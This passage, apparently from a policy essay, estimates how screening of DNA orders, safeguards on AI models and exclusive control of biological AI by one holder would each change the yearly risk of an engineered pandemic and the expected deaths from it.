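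The institute's combined figure doesn't separate screening from the measures on models. Suppose for illustration that the two work independently and stop the same share of the added risk. Each must then stop about 68% to bring 0.95 points down to 0.10, and either one alone would leave about 0.31. Under these assumptions, a single holder with screening would do better than all the safeguards together if h + 0.31L is below 0.10. With L at 5%, h could be as high as about 0.085. With L at 25%, where a holder without screening always did worse, h could still be as high as about 0.02.

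Screening also affects people who don't use AI. Some of the 0.3% baseline must come from attackers who could succeed with ordinary resources, and a monopoly on AI would not stop them. The 0.4% may therefore combine a baseline that screening has lowered with an AI contribution of more than 0.10 points. If so, adding a single holder to screening could bring the total below the experts' initial 0.3%, which a single holder alone could not do.

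The strongest combination would keep all the safeguards ready for when the monopoly ends. A rival developer that then reached the same capability would have to keep its model closed and make it resistant to jailbreaks, and DNA companies would screen their orders. Losing exclusivity would raise the added risk to 0.10 points instead of 0.95, and the average would be h + 0.10L. With h at 0.02 and L at 25%, the average is 0.045 points, less than half the risk that would remain with safeguards alone. This works only if the monopoly ends with another closed model. If it ends with a downloadable model that anyone can modify, only screening and the other physical defences remain.

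The same calculation shows that a single holder can add little when the safeguards are good. Even a perfect holder, with h and L both at zero, could remove only the remaining 0.10 points. With safeguards that work half as well, a perfect holder could remove 0.525 points. Exclusive control is therefore most valuable when safeguards are weak, as they are now. American screening rules apply only to federally funded scientists, and powerful open-weight models keep appearing.

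If an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, Righetti's central figure, removing 0.10 percentage points of yearly risk would save an average of 2,500 lives a year. But expected deaths depend as much on the size of an attack as on its probability. In Righetti's scenario where AI also helps people find a more dangerous virus, the yearly risk rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000. If a state with exclusive use of the best design tools could make a weapon ten times as deadly as an amateur's, each point of h would add ten times as many expected deaths as a point of risk from outsiders, and the limit of 0.05 would fall to 0.005.

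Exclusive control could also lead to more deaths by slowing work on vaccines and outbreak detection. The tournament in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also covered natural pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. For 2031 to 2050, the median forecasts work out to a yearly chance of about 0.06% among superforecasters and 0.2% among experts. At 80 million deaths per pandemic, that averages 48,000 to 160,000 deaths a year. If a monopoly on biological AI made these pandemics 2% to 5% deadlier, the extra deaths would cancel out the 2,500 lives a year that even a perfect holder could save on top of working safeguards. Slowing the work that much is quite possible if the holder shuts out most researchers, and much less likely if it gives defenders access.
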